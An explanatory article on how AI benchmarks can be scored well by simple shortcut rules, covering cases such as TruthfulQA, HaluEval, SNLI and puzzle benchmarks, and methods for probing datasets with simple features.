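# Whether AI benchmarks can be solved by a few shortcut rules

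## What is a shortcut in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, with a method for scoring the responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, and researchers use the scores to compare models and track progress. A shortcut is a way to score well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Some shortcuts are very simple, such as choosing the shorter of two answers.

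An item in a benchmark is a question or task, together with whatever a grader needs to mark it. The pass criterion determines whether a response counts as correct. Often it is an answer key, a list of correct answers that a program compares with the response. It can also be a program that runs the model's code, a rubric, a human rater or a second language model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a model judge and 13.0% on human ratings. One of the paper's examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A response passes if its answer matches the key, regardless of the reasoning used to reach it.

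Someone who guesses on a quiz of 100 items, each with a question, one true answer and one false answer, scores about 50. If the true answer happens to be the shorter one in 70 of the items, perhaps because the writers padded the false ones with invented detail, anyone who always picks the shorter answer scores 70 without reading the questions. "Pick the shorter answer" is a decision rule, an explicit instruction that maps features of an item to an answer. Length is a surface feature, a property of the text that a program can compute without understanding it.

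That 70 changes what every other score on the quiz means. It is the quiz's floor, the score of the best known trivial strategy. A model that scores 75 is halfway between random guessing and a perfect score, but only five points above the floor. It might know half the answers and guess the rest, which gives 50 plus 25. It might also know only 17 answers and pick the shorter option on the other 83, which also gives about 75. The total doesn't show which of these the model did.

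A length rule's score of 70 shows that length can be used to answer many of the quiz's questions, but it doesn't show that a particular model scored 75 by relying on length. Anyone with the items and the key can check the rule's score without running a model. Testing whether the model relied on length takes an experiment, such as rewriting the answers to equal length and seeing whether the model's score drops.

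### Probes, cross-validation and AUC

In a real dataset, nobody knows the shortcut rule in advance. Researchers look for one by running a probe, a deliberately limited predictor, on the benchmark to see how high it can score without the intended ability. A probe may be limited in what it computes, such as word counts or the number of negations, or in what it sees. A partial-input test limits what the probe sees by hiding part of each item, such as the question.

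A probe can also score well by memorizing the items it was fitted on. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) gives the example of a medical dataset that includes each patient's name. A rule based on names correctly classifies every patient in the data it was fitted on, but is useless for new patients. So the researcher has to fit the probe on some items and score it on others. In cross-validation, the researcher splits the dataset into, for example, five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until every item has a prediction from a probe that wasn't fitted on it. Related items should stay in the same part. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), which probed TruthfulQA and thirteen other benchmarks, kept both answers to a question together so that no probe could be trained on one and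 tested on the other.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If every question has four options and one correct answer, a probe that labels every option incorrect is right 75% of the time without having learned anything. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Namjoo and colleagues made AUC their main measure after finding that high accuracy on two of their datasets roughly matched the share of the more common label.

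### Shortcuts in the items and shortcuts in the grading

In the quiz, the shortcut is in the dataset, because the items give away the answer even though the answer key is correct. A shortcut can also be in the pass criterion, when the grader accepts responses that did not do the task. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites a 2019 finding about paraphrasing, where the task is to put a sentence in other words. On many of the datasets, returning the original sentence unchanged inflated the score. A formula that counts words shared with a reference paraphrase will give a copy high marks.

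How to fix a shortcut depends on where it is. New sentences would not have helped the paraphrasing tests, because the problem was in the formula. A stricter grader would not help the quiz, because the short answers are correct. When a language model does the grading, there may be no written rule to inspect.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists encountered this problem when testing a horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed German audiences a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums, dates and spelling questions with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse both with questioners who knew the answer and with questioners who didn't. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% if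 nobody present did. In another test, two people each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so neither could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. He got 29 of 31 right when the test was repeated with the result known.

With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Questioners were cueing him without meaning to. They bent forward slightly after asking a question, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped.

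Pfungst thus had evidence both that the questioners' movements gave the answer away and that Hans depended on seeing them. A weaker control would not have shown this dependence. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials with them, observers could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see, which implied that Hans did not need visual signs.

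### From one-feature rules to one-sentence classifiers

In 1993, Holte reported on a program that finds the single most useful feature in a table of data and builds a rule from that feature alone. He compared it on 16 commonly used datasets with C4, a leading program of the time that built decision trees, which chain together tests on several features. The one-feature rules were only 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average, and two datasets accounted for much of that gap. On the other 14, the average gap was 3.1 points. On a dataset of mushrooms, a one-feature rule was 98.4% accurate, compared with 100% for the full tree.

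Holte proposed using the accuracy of the best one-feature rule as the floor for new methods to beat, in place of the usual baseline, the share of the most common label. A 1994 reply, *In Defense of C4.5*, argued that the small gap remaining above that floor still mattered. Holte judged that nine of the 16 datasets were, or very probably were, typical of problems that arise in practice, and his rules did worst on the two that looked specially engineered to be easy. Neither side claimed that the datasets were broken. In the mushroom dataset, the telling feature was smell, and if smell really does separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, a rule that uses it can do the job. A short rule like this is a shortcut only when people take the score as evidence of something more.

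In natural language inference, each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). One premise in SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The label depends on the relation between the two sentences, so one sentence alone should not be enough to determine it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier, which looks only at words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI,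 a successor with more varied text, it reached about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

The giveaways came from the way people wrote the items. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write three hypotheses, one for each label. They often added "not" or "nobody" to make a contradiction, supplied a cause or purpose to make a neutral sentence, and replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", to make an entailed one. The example in their instructions used some of the same patterns. No single word was common enough to explain the 67%, which came from many small cues together.

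Language models produce similar patterns when they write such sentences. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 82% and 88% on items written by GPT-4, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI's own items.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the one-sentence test on ten datasets. Their model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. They argued that such a model should be used as the baseline instead.

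The probe found no shortcuts in the other four datasets, but they may still contain shortcuts it can't detect. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with a constructed dataset in which every hypothesis appears three times, each time with the name of the label ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction") in place of the premise. A probe that reads only hypotheses can do no better than chance, while any model that reads the premise gets a perfect score. The best result from the probes tried so far is therefore only a lower bound on how much of a benchmark shortcuts can solve.

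To test whether models of the day relied on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test items into those their classifier had labelled correctly and those it had not. The strongest of three models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model relied on the cues, but it is a poor measure of how much, because items can be hard for other reasons and the second group may contain cues that the classifier missed.

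### The word "not"

A year later, a sharper experiment used a test of argument. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the task is to choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason might be that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded from its first trials that looking at the words alone would not solve it. BERT, a language model from Google, later scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people.

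Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tried to explain BERT's result. In 64% of the items, just one of the two statements contains the word "not", and that statement is right 61% of the time. Choosing it in those items and guessing in the rest would score only about 57%. On the test portion alone, the statement with "not" was right only 52% of the time, so this rule cannot by itself explain BERT's result. But BERT still scored as high as 71% when trained on the two statements alone, without the claim or reason.

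That 71% shows that the statements contained usable cues, but not whether BERT relied on them when it had the whole argument. To find out, Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each cue word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. The arguments were as sound as before, but BERT, trained on the original items, fell to 53% in its best run and 50% on average. This is much better evidence about the model than the partial-input score, because the experiment removed the cues without changing the task.

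### Shortcut learning and validity

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups cases like these under the name "shortcuts", which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a simple example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new images of the same kind but drops to guessing when the shapes move, because it has learned position. Cross-validation weeds out rules that fit only the items they were learned from, but it would not have exposed this shortcut because the held-out images share the same pattern.

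The definition is stricter than the plain sense of a shortcut as a way to score without the ability, since it also requires a failure somewhere else. It also barely covers graders that accept a copied sentence. But Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunities a dataset offers from the rule a model learns, just as one can distinguish a quiz that a length rule can solve from a model that used the rule to solve it.

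Shortcuts matter for a benchmark's validity, which is whether a score means what people say it means. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower requirement, internal validity: the ability under test should explain the performance, with no help from unrelated abilities or biases in the data. An available shortcut is enough to put this in doubt. If a rule based on length scores 70, nobody can credit a model's 75 to knowledge without further evidence, even if the model never used the rule. The paper found that classifiers using simple text features could predict the answers in several of 19 benchmarks, but it describes its evidence that language models rely on such patterns as inconclusive.

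Construct validity is the broader requirement that a benchmark's score be evidence for claims about what the benchmark is named after, such as reasoning, truthfulness or safety. Internal validity is a precondition for it. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. A benchmark can lack construct validity even if it has no known shortcut. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more similar to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

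## Which benchmarks have been solved by a handful of rules?

The classifier that labelled SNLI hypotheses without their premises had to combine many weak cues, but on some other benchmarks a one-sentence rule scores about as high as language models, or higher. The rule may give the same answer to every item, use a single surface feature such as length, or compare the answer options with each other. In puzzle benchmarks, where a program produced the answer key, the rule may repeat what the program did. The table lists the clearest cases.

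| Benchmark | Rule | Random guessing | Rule's score | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original multiple choice | Choose the odd one out | 22.4% | 73% | 60% (GPT-4 at release), 80.8% (best by November 2024) |
| HaluEval, question-answering part | Call an answer false if it is longer than 27 characters | about 50% | 93.3% | 62.6% (GPT-3.5) |
| TriviaQA, as a choice between two answers | Choose the shorter answer | 50% | 88.8% | – |
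| Graph colouring, scored against a published colouring | Give each point the first colour its neighbours leave free | 19.1% | 100% of the graphs it can finish, about 69% of all | 14–17% |
| N-queens boards with several solutions, scored against a published one | Take the first valid board in dictionary order | – | 100% | – |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | Apply the rules of Sudoku | – | 100% | 27–34% |
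| Questions with a hidden constraint that always applies | Always choose the option that respects the constraint | 50% | 100% | 80–100% |

The last column lists the models each rule was compared with. They differ greatly in age and size, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do.

### Comparing the options: TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. In the original multiple-choice version, a model must pick the one true answer from a list. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that the true answer can often be identified from the list alone. The analysis covers 256 of the questions and uses two heuristics. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, did it with Mark Kurzeja while working on a Google DeepMind project.

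One heuristic drops every option that implies another option. Only one option can be correct, so an option can't be the answer if it would make another one true as well. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine. The options are that it can't, that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and that it can. The second and third each imply the fourth, so the heuristic drops them. Someone who knows nothing about the subject then has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly instead of one in four.

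The other heuristic is to choose the odd one out. Another question is what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. In two of the six options you fall into the lake, and in three others you drown, die, or fall in love with yourself. The remaining option, that nothing happens, is the odd one out, and it is correct. This heuristic probably works so often because the writers needed several false answers per question, and variations on one myth are easy to write.

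Random guessing on the 256 questions scores 22.4%. Dropping options that imply others before guessing raises this to 49.2%, and always choosing the odd one out scores 73%. TurnTrout also combined the two heuristics by applying both and guessing among the options left by whichever one left fewer. In theory this scores 79.6%, just below the best published result at the time, 80.8%. Both heuristics failed on only 37 of the questions.

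A colleague, Alex Cloud, pointed out a logical error in how Turner first labelled the implications. Turner now says the 49.2% figure is probably slightly too high and the 79.6% figure may be too. Turner did not relabel the questions but expects the conclusions to stand.

The 79.6% also depends on a person deciding which options imply which and which one is odd. To automate this, Turner had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, make both decisions without seeing the question, and a short program then guessed among the remaining options. This version scored 66.6%, which is well below the theoretical 79.6% but three times the score of random guessing. It also beat GPT-4, which saw the questions and scored 60% at release.

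These "rules" are short only when written in English, because applying them takes a good deal of language understanding. No simple program can tell that a story about Jesus implies something about water, for example. Applying the rules may also take some of the knowledge that TruthfulQA is meant to test. Many options repeat the content of the question, so Gemini could sometimes have picked an option as the odd one out because it recognized the statement as true. The 66.6% is good evidence that the answer can often be guessed from the options alone, but weaker evidence that a system could score this high without any factual knowledge. Rules that a program can compute from the text don't need such knowledge, and Namjoo and colleagues looked for rules of this kind in TruthfulQA.

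These results don't show that the high-scoring models used the heuristics. The TruthfulQA team released a two-option version in response to a draft of the analysis, and concluded that models probably don't exploit the shortcuts when they answer without solved examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% with 256 solved examples in its prompt. It may have picked up the pattern from them, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm that.

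### Length: HaluEval and TriviaQA

In HaluEval, a model is given some background knowledge, a question and a candidate answer, and has to judge whether the answer is hallucinated, meaning fluent but with made-up content. TurnTrout found that the hallucinated answers tend to be longer. In the question-answering part, genuine answers are most often under 25 characters long, while hallucinated ones cluster around 50. A rule that labels every answer over 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. The best length cut-offs for the dialogue and summarization parts scored 82.6% and 67.4%, compared with 72.4% and 58.5% for GPT-3.5.

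A program can apply this rule by counting characters, whereas the TruthfulQA heuristics need a reader. Turner and Kurzeja chose each cut-off to fit the same items they scored it on, which inflates a rule's score. The effect should be small, though, because each cut-off is a single number fitted to thousands of items.

A second test of HaluEval used a rule with no cut-off to tune: always choose the shortest answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that reads a language model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. A detector that had only learned to track answer length would look accurate on a benchmark with a length shortcut, so the researchers tried the rule on 14 candidate benchmarks. With one right and one wrong answer per question, it scored 95.9% on HaluEval and 88.8% on TriviaQA. The researchers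 left both out of their experiments.

HaluEval's shortcut exists because people wrote the correct answers and a language model generated the incorrect ones, which are 11.6 tokens longer on average (a token is a word or part of a word). The wording also differs, and a classifier that sees only which words an answer contains separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.966. In TriviaQA the average difference in length is only 3.3 tokens, but it is consistent enough for the rule to work. This shortcut applies only to the two-answer version of TriviaQA, since the original has open-ended questions with no wrong answers to choose from.

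Choosing the shortest answer scored below chance on each of the 12 benchmarks that the researchers kept. The rule scored 3.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 12.8% on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Questions on both benchmarks have four options, so chance is 25%.

However, a score far below chance doesn't rule out a length shortcut. If the right answer is almost never the shortest, a test-taker can do better by avoiding short answers. Story Cloze asks which of two endings fits a story, and the shorter ending was right in 39.3% of items, so the longer one could be right in as many as 60.7%. Ties may explain part of the shortfall from chance. The researchers counted an item as solved only if the right answer was shorter than every wrong one, so a tie for shortest would presumably count as a miss. This probably explains the 1.4% on FACTOR-news,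 where each wrong option changes a single fact in the right one and many options must be the same length. To rule out a length shortcut, the researchers would also have needed to test a rule that picks the longest answer.

Choosing answers by length often gives only a modest advantage. TurnTrout found that the shorter answer was right 65% of the time in a two-answer hallucination dataset, against 50% for guessing. The dataset's creators built it to change a model's behaviour, not to serve as a benchmark. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tried rules based on length, word overlap and the odd one out on six video question-answering benchmarks. The rules scored between 2.9 and 9.7 points above chance, with the largest gain on EgoSchema, where they reached 29.7% and chance is 20%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model they tested, scored 80.6% on EgoSchema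 and between 68% and 87% across the six, so simple rules like these explain little of its score on these benchmarks.

### Answer keys that follow a recipe: puzzles

Shortcuts in multiple-choice benchmarks come from the way people or models write wrong answers. In puzzle benchmarks, which don't list wrong answers, shortcuts can come from the way the answer key is made. Some puzzles have several correct answers, and a program picks one for the key. Anyone who works out how the program picks can reproduce the key.

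Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, tested a method that forces a language model's output to obey a set of constraints. With the method on, every Sudoku grid obeys the rules of Sudoku, whatever the model would otherwise have output. To find out what the model was still contributing, they ran five standard puzzle and planning benchmarks without a model. They concluded that rules alone solve three of the five: graph colouring, N-queens and Sudoku. The three cases are quite different, though.

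In the graph-colouring task, each item is a network of eight or ten points, some joined by lines. The solver has to give each point one of three colours so that no two joined points share a colour. The rule takes the points in order and gives each the first colour that none of its neighbours already has. For three points joined in a chain, the rule gives red, blue, red. Red, blue, green is also valid, but it doesn't match the published answer, even after renaming the colours.

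The rule reproduced the published colouring on 309 of 309 graphs "where three colors suffice". The test set has 447 graphs, and Su and Zhang report valid three-colour solutions for all of them, so the 309 are presumably the graphs that this particular rule can colour with three colours. It would need a fourth colour on the other 138, which puts its score on the whole test set at about 69%. Two small open models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, scored far lower, matching the published colouring on 14% to 17% of graphs, even though the method guaranteed them a valid colouring every time. Choosing at random among the valid colourings would match 19.1%.

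In N-queens, the solver places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, with some queens already in place. Solutions can be put in dictionary order by listing the queens' columns row by row from the top, so a board that begins 1, 5, 8 comes before one that begins 1, 6, 8. On all 405 boards that had more than one solution and were small enough to check, the published answer was the first solution in this order. A program that tries the columns from left to right and stops at the first success will find it. Unlike with the colouring rule, the program still has to solve the puzzle, and the rule only determines which solution to submit.

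Both recipes matter only if an answer must match the published one to pass. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which released the two puzzle sets, scores them differently. It checks whether a board obeys the rules, counts the lines that join two points of the same colour, and measures how many of the valid solutions a model finds in 20 attempts. Any valid solution passes the first two checks. The recipes are therefore a problem for later users who score by matching, as Su and Zhang did in one of their measures, but not for the original results.

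Models do very well under the original criteria. The model that Baek and colleagues introduced solved 99.5% of the 8 × 8 boards and 89.7% of the 10 × 10 boards on the first attempt. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) reports 100% and 99.51%, with no colouring errors. But *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) reports that a method with one hand-set parameter and no training also made no colouring errors on the ten-point graphs, while a trained network with 27 million parameters made about 183. The hand-set method produces valid colourings, as the task requires, so it isn't exploiting the answer key. Since such a simple method can get a perfect score on these graphs, a perfect score on them is not evidence of sophisticated reasoning.

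Sudoku is different again, because each of the benchmark's 900 puzzles (on a 4 × 4 grid) has only one solution. Su and Zhang's method enforces the rules, so it still solved all 900 when they replaced the model's preferences with equal preferences for every digit. Without the rules enforced, the two models solved 27% and 34%. It would be odd to call the rules of Sudoku a shortcut, and a model that gets the grid right by itself has done the task. But when a system combines a model with a solver, its score reflects the solver alone, and replacing the model with a random one would not change it.

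The other two benchmarks in the audit come from NATURAL PLAN, a set of planning tasks. In meeting planning, the solver must fit meetings with several people into one day. Su and Zhang allowed it to skip people and scored the number of meetings as a share of the maximum. They found no rule that solves this version, but they did find a misleading baseline. A solver with equal preferences for every choice scored 0 because it broke every tie by skipping the person. A solver with random preferences scored 62.6%. LLaDA-8B beat that by 21 points, while Dream-7B scored 55.8%, worse than random. Compared with a baseline of 0, both models would have appeared to plan well.

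Rules alone were less effective on trip planning. The flight connections and dates typically left about five possible itineraries, and guessing among them would succeed 24.3% of the time. With the same constraints enforced, Dream-7B found the right itinerary in 92.1% of cases and LLaDA-8B in 84.7%.

### The same answer every time

The shortest possible rule ignores the item and gives the same answer every time. Su and Zhang calculated how well such a rule would do on a number puzzle they built, in which the solver must combine three numbers with two arithmetic operations to reach a target. There are 96 ways to fill in the expression and only one is right, so guessing scores 1%. The best fixed answer, which uses the same arrangement of positions and operations for all 500 puzzles, scores 13.2%. None of their three models did better. The highest score was 9.4%, and it required the model to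 generate eight candidates and a scoring procedure to pick one. Compared only with random guessing, that 9.4% would have looked like real but weak arithmetic ability.

A shortcut rule can also be to always favour the same kind of consideration, rather than always give the same answer. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. Researchers have since collected similar questions, in which an obvious consideration, such as a short distance, suggests one answer but an unstated constraint requires the other.

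If the constraint applies in every item, the option that respects it is always correct. A model that always answers "drive" gets full marks on the walk-or-drive questions without using any information about where the car is. Across more varied questions, the rule becomes "choose the option that would be right if there were a constraint", which takes some understanding to apply.

To separate this preference from reasoning, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. The two versions of a question differ by a small edit that removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit changes a couch into a lamp, which a person can carry. The researchers measured how often a model chose the constraint-respecting action when the constraint was present (*p*<sub>A</sub>) and when it was absent (*p*<sub>R</sub>), and called the difference selectivity:

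*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always respects the constraint has *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>R</sub> = 1, so its selectivity is 0. Its accuracy over both versions, (1 + *S*)/2, is 50%, the same as guessing. On the constraint-present questions alone, it would score 100%.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the questions with a constraint, the best of ten models. But it also chose the constraint-respecting action in 18% of cases without a constraint, which lowered its accuracy over both versions to 91% and its rank to fourth. Llama 4 Scout did so in 39% of those cases, compared with about 10% for human raters. All ten models were more accurate on the questions with a constraint than over both versions, by 4 to 11 points.

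The constant preference would therefore solve a benchmark made only of constraint-present questions, but none of the ten models always chose the constraint-respecting action whether or not the constraint was present. Even Llama 4 Scout was far from doing so. Li and colleagues name *BrainBench* (2026) as a benchmark that scores constraint-present questions without a matching version. The best of eight models scored 80.3% on its 100 brainteasers. These fall into 20 categories, each aimed at a different kind of reasoning failure, so following one constant preference might not solve many of them.

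## How can a dataset be tested with simple features?

Most of the rules in the last section came from someone noticing a pattern, such as hallucinated answers being longer than genuine ones. Anyone who has the items and the answer key can also search for shortcuts systematically by running probes, starting with the simplest. These take minutes, and their results are easy to understand. More elaborate probes can reveal shortcuts that no reader would notice, but their results are harder to interpret.

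### Constant answers

The simplest test is to give the same answer to every item. On a multiple-choice benchmark, this means choosing option A for every question, then option B, and so on. If always choosing B scores 40% on questions with four options, B is the correct answer too often, and shuffling the options removes the shortcut.

Shuffling doesn't help when every item has the same possible answers, such as "true" and "false". In that case the researcher finds the most frequent answer in one part of the dataset and gives it to every item in the rest. This also works for open-ended questions, where the most frequent answer might be "yes" or "2". A high score means that one answer is much more common than the others. The probe doesn't use the items themselves, so it misses every shortcut that depends on their text. Researchers still need its score as a baseline, because another probe must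 score higher to provide evidence of a further shortcut.

### One feature at a time

The next probes pick the longest or shortest option. A program computes one number for each option, here its length, and chooses the option with the highest or lowest number. Piercy and colleagues' published pseudocode for their video benchmarks gives partial credit for ties. If the right option ties for first place with two others, the item counts as one third, the average score for guessing among the three.

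The same program can run other rules by computing a different number. For word overlap, it counts the words and short phrases that an option shares with the question. To find the odd one out, it measures how much wording each option shares with each of the others and picks the option with the lowest average. Piercy and colleagues also ran the reverse rule, which picks the option most similar to the rest. That rule would work on a test whose writers made every wrong answer by changing a detail of the right one.

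Some datasets pass these checks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested a large bank of four-option legal exam questions. Choosing the longest option scored 27.8%, choosing the shortest scored 25.3%, and no rule based on length or position scored above 30.1%. Ovcharov also checked whether a text search could find the answers, since the question writers might have copied the right options from statutes and invented the wrong ones. In 19.6% of the questions, the search found the opening words of exactly one option, and that option was right 65.1% of the time. Choosing it answers 12.8% of all questions correctly, and guessing on the rest would bring the total to about 33%, slightly above the best length or position rule.

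Other datasets fail such tests badly. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports that the right answer was longer than every other option in over 55% of the benchmark's own questions, compared with an expected 25%. The word "always" appeared in 49 options, all of them wrong, and "may" appeared in 13, all of them right.

The developers lengthened 136 wrong answers, which lowered the score from always choosing the longest answer from 55% to 43.2%. That is still far above the 25% expected by chance with four options, although, as the developers argue, the strategy now fails more often than it succeeds. They also replaced "always" with words such as "invariably" and "necessarily", which also appear only in wrong answers. A probe would now miss this shortcut if it looked for one word, but would still find it by counting all absolute terms together.

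Searching through words one by one also finds some that predict the answer only by chance. If a word occurs in just three options, each in a different question, all three will be correct by chance about one time in 64. A large dataset contains hundreds of rare words, so several will look like perfect cues. The researcher should therefore pick the words on one part of the data and test them on another.

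When a single feature scores high, the shortcut is easy to state and anyone can use it. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut. For example, long answers might tend to be right in the science questions and wrong in the history questions, which would give answer length a low score overall. Several features might also predict the answers well together even if each is weak alone.

### Six features together

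Logistic regression is a standard way to combine features. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and converts the sum into a probability:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>6</sub>*z*<sub>6</sub>

The *z* values are the features of one answer, rescaled to be comparable. The program fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to the training data. A positive weight means the feature is more common in correct answers.

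Namjoo and colleagues used this method in September 2026 to audit the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The probe sees an answer without its question and computes six features:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much of it consists of hedging words, such as "probably"
- how many words it has
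- how long the words are on average
- what share of the words are distinct

With these features alone, the probe classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Chance is 50% and 0.5.

Most of this comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues removed both negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowered it only to 0.707.

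TruthfulQA is about popular misconceptions, and "no" is often the natural reply to a misconception. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is therefore not just careless writing. But a test-taker who knows the pattern can still use it without knowing any of the facts. To confirm that the probe does not detect truth, they tested it on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length, and it selected the false answer in every pair.

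Namjoo and colleagues point out that the probe's score of 68.9% is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard, 66.9%. The comparison is weak because the leaderboard models answer the questions while the probe classifies answers one at a time, and because the top entry in May 2026 was a small model with 8 billion parameters.

### Keeping both answers together

Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same part of the five-part cross-validation. With a purely random split, about 80% of the scored answers would have had their partner in the training data. Two answers to one question often share much of their wording, so a word-based probe could match answers to the same question instead of learning a general pattern.

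This can make the score too low or too high. Suppose the training data includes the true answer "Cracking your knuckles is harmless", and the probe has to classify "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". If the probe has learned to associate "knuckles" with true answers, it will get this one wrong. Such errors make its score too low, which could hide a real shortcut. A more flexible probe might learn that the answer paired with a true one is always false, and its score would be too high. Scores are also too high when related items share a label, as when a dataset contains several rewordings of the same false claim.

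A probe that uses only six measurements of style can memorize little in this way, so a random split would probably not have changed the 68.9% much. Grouping matters more for probes that use individual words as features.

The pairs also matter for judging whether a result could be due to chance. Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within pairs and reran the audit 10,000 times. The AUC averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the real result of 0.715 is nearly 13 standard deviations above that average.

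### The same six features on other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks. For most, they gave the probe only part of each item, such as a hypothesis without its premise or an answer without its question.

| Benchmark | Text the probe classifies | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question-answering part | Genuine and hallucinated answers | 0.973 | 94.4% |
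| MedHallu | Genuine and hallucinated medical answers | 0.821 | 74.2% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | True and false answers | 0.715 | 68.9% |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 0.641 | 62.2% |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 0.591 | 55.8% |
| MultiRC | Answers to reading questions | 0.588 | 60.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Model-written sentences | 0.580 | 72.7% |
| FEVER | Factual claims | 0.578 | 54.8% |
| ANLI | Hypotheses | 0.559 | 53.0% |
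| VitaminC | Factual claims | 0.550 | 58.3% |
| OpenBookQA | Answers to science questions | 0.542 | 75.0% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.525 | 61.8% |
| PIQA | Solutions to everyday tasks | 0.509 | 50.2% |
| RTE | Hypotheses | 0.500 | 48.7% |

AUC is a safer measure than accuracy because the proportion of wrong options doesn't affect it. The probe's accuracy is higher on OpenBookQA than on TruthfulQA, but a probe that labels every OpenBookQA option as incorrect also scores 75%. Judged by AUC, the probe learned very little from OpenBookQA. Similarly, its accuracy on SelfCheckGPT is 72.7%, but its AUC is only 0.580.

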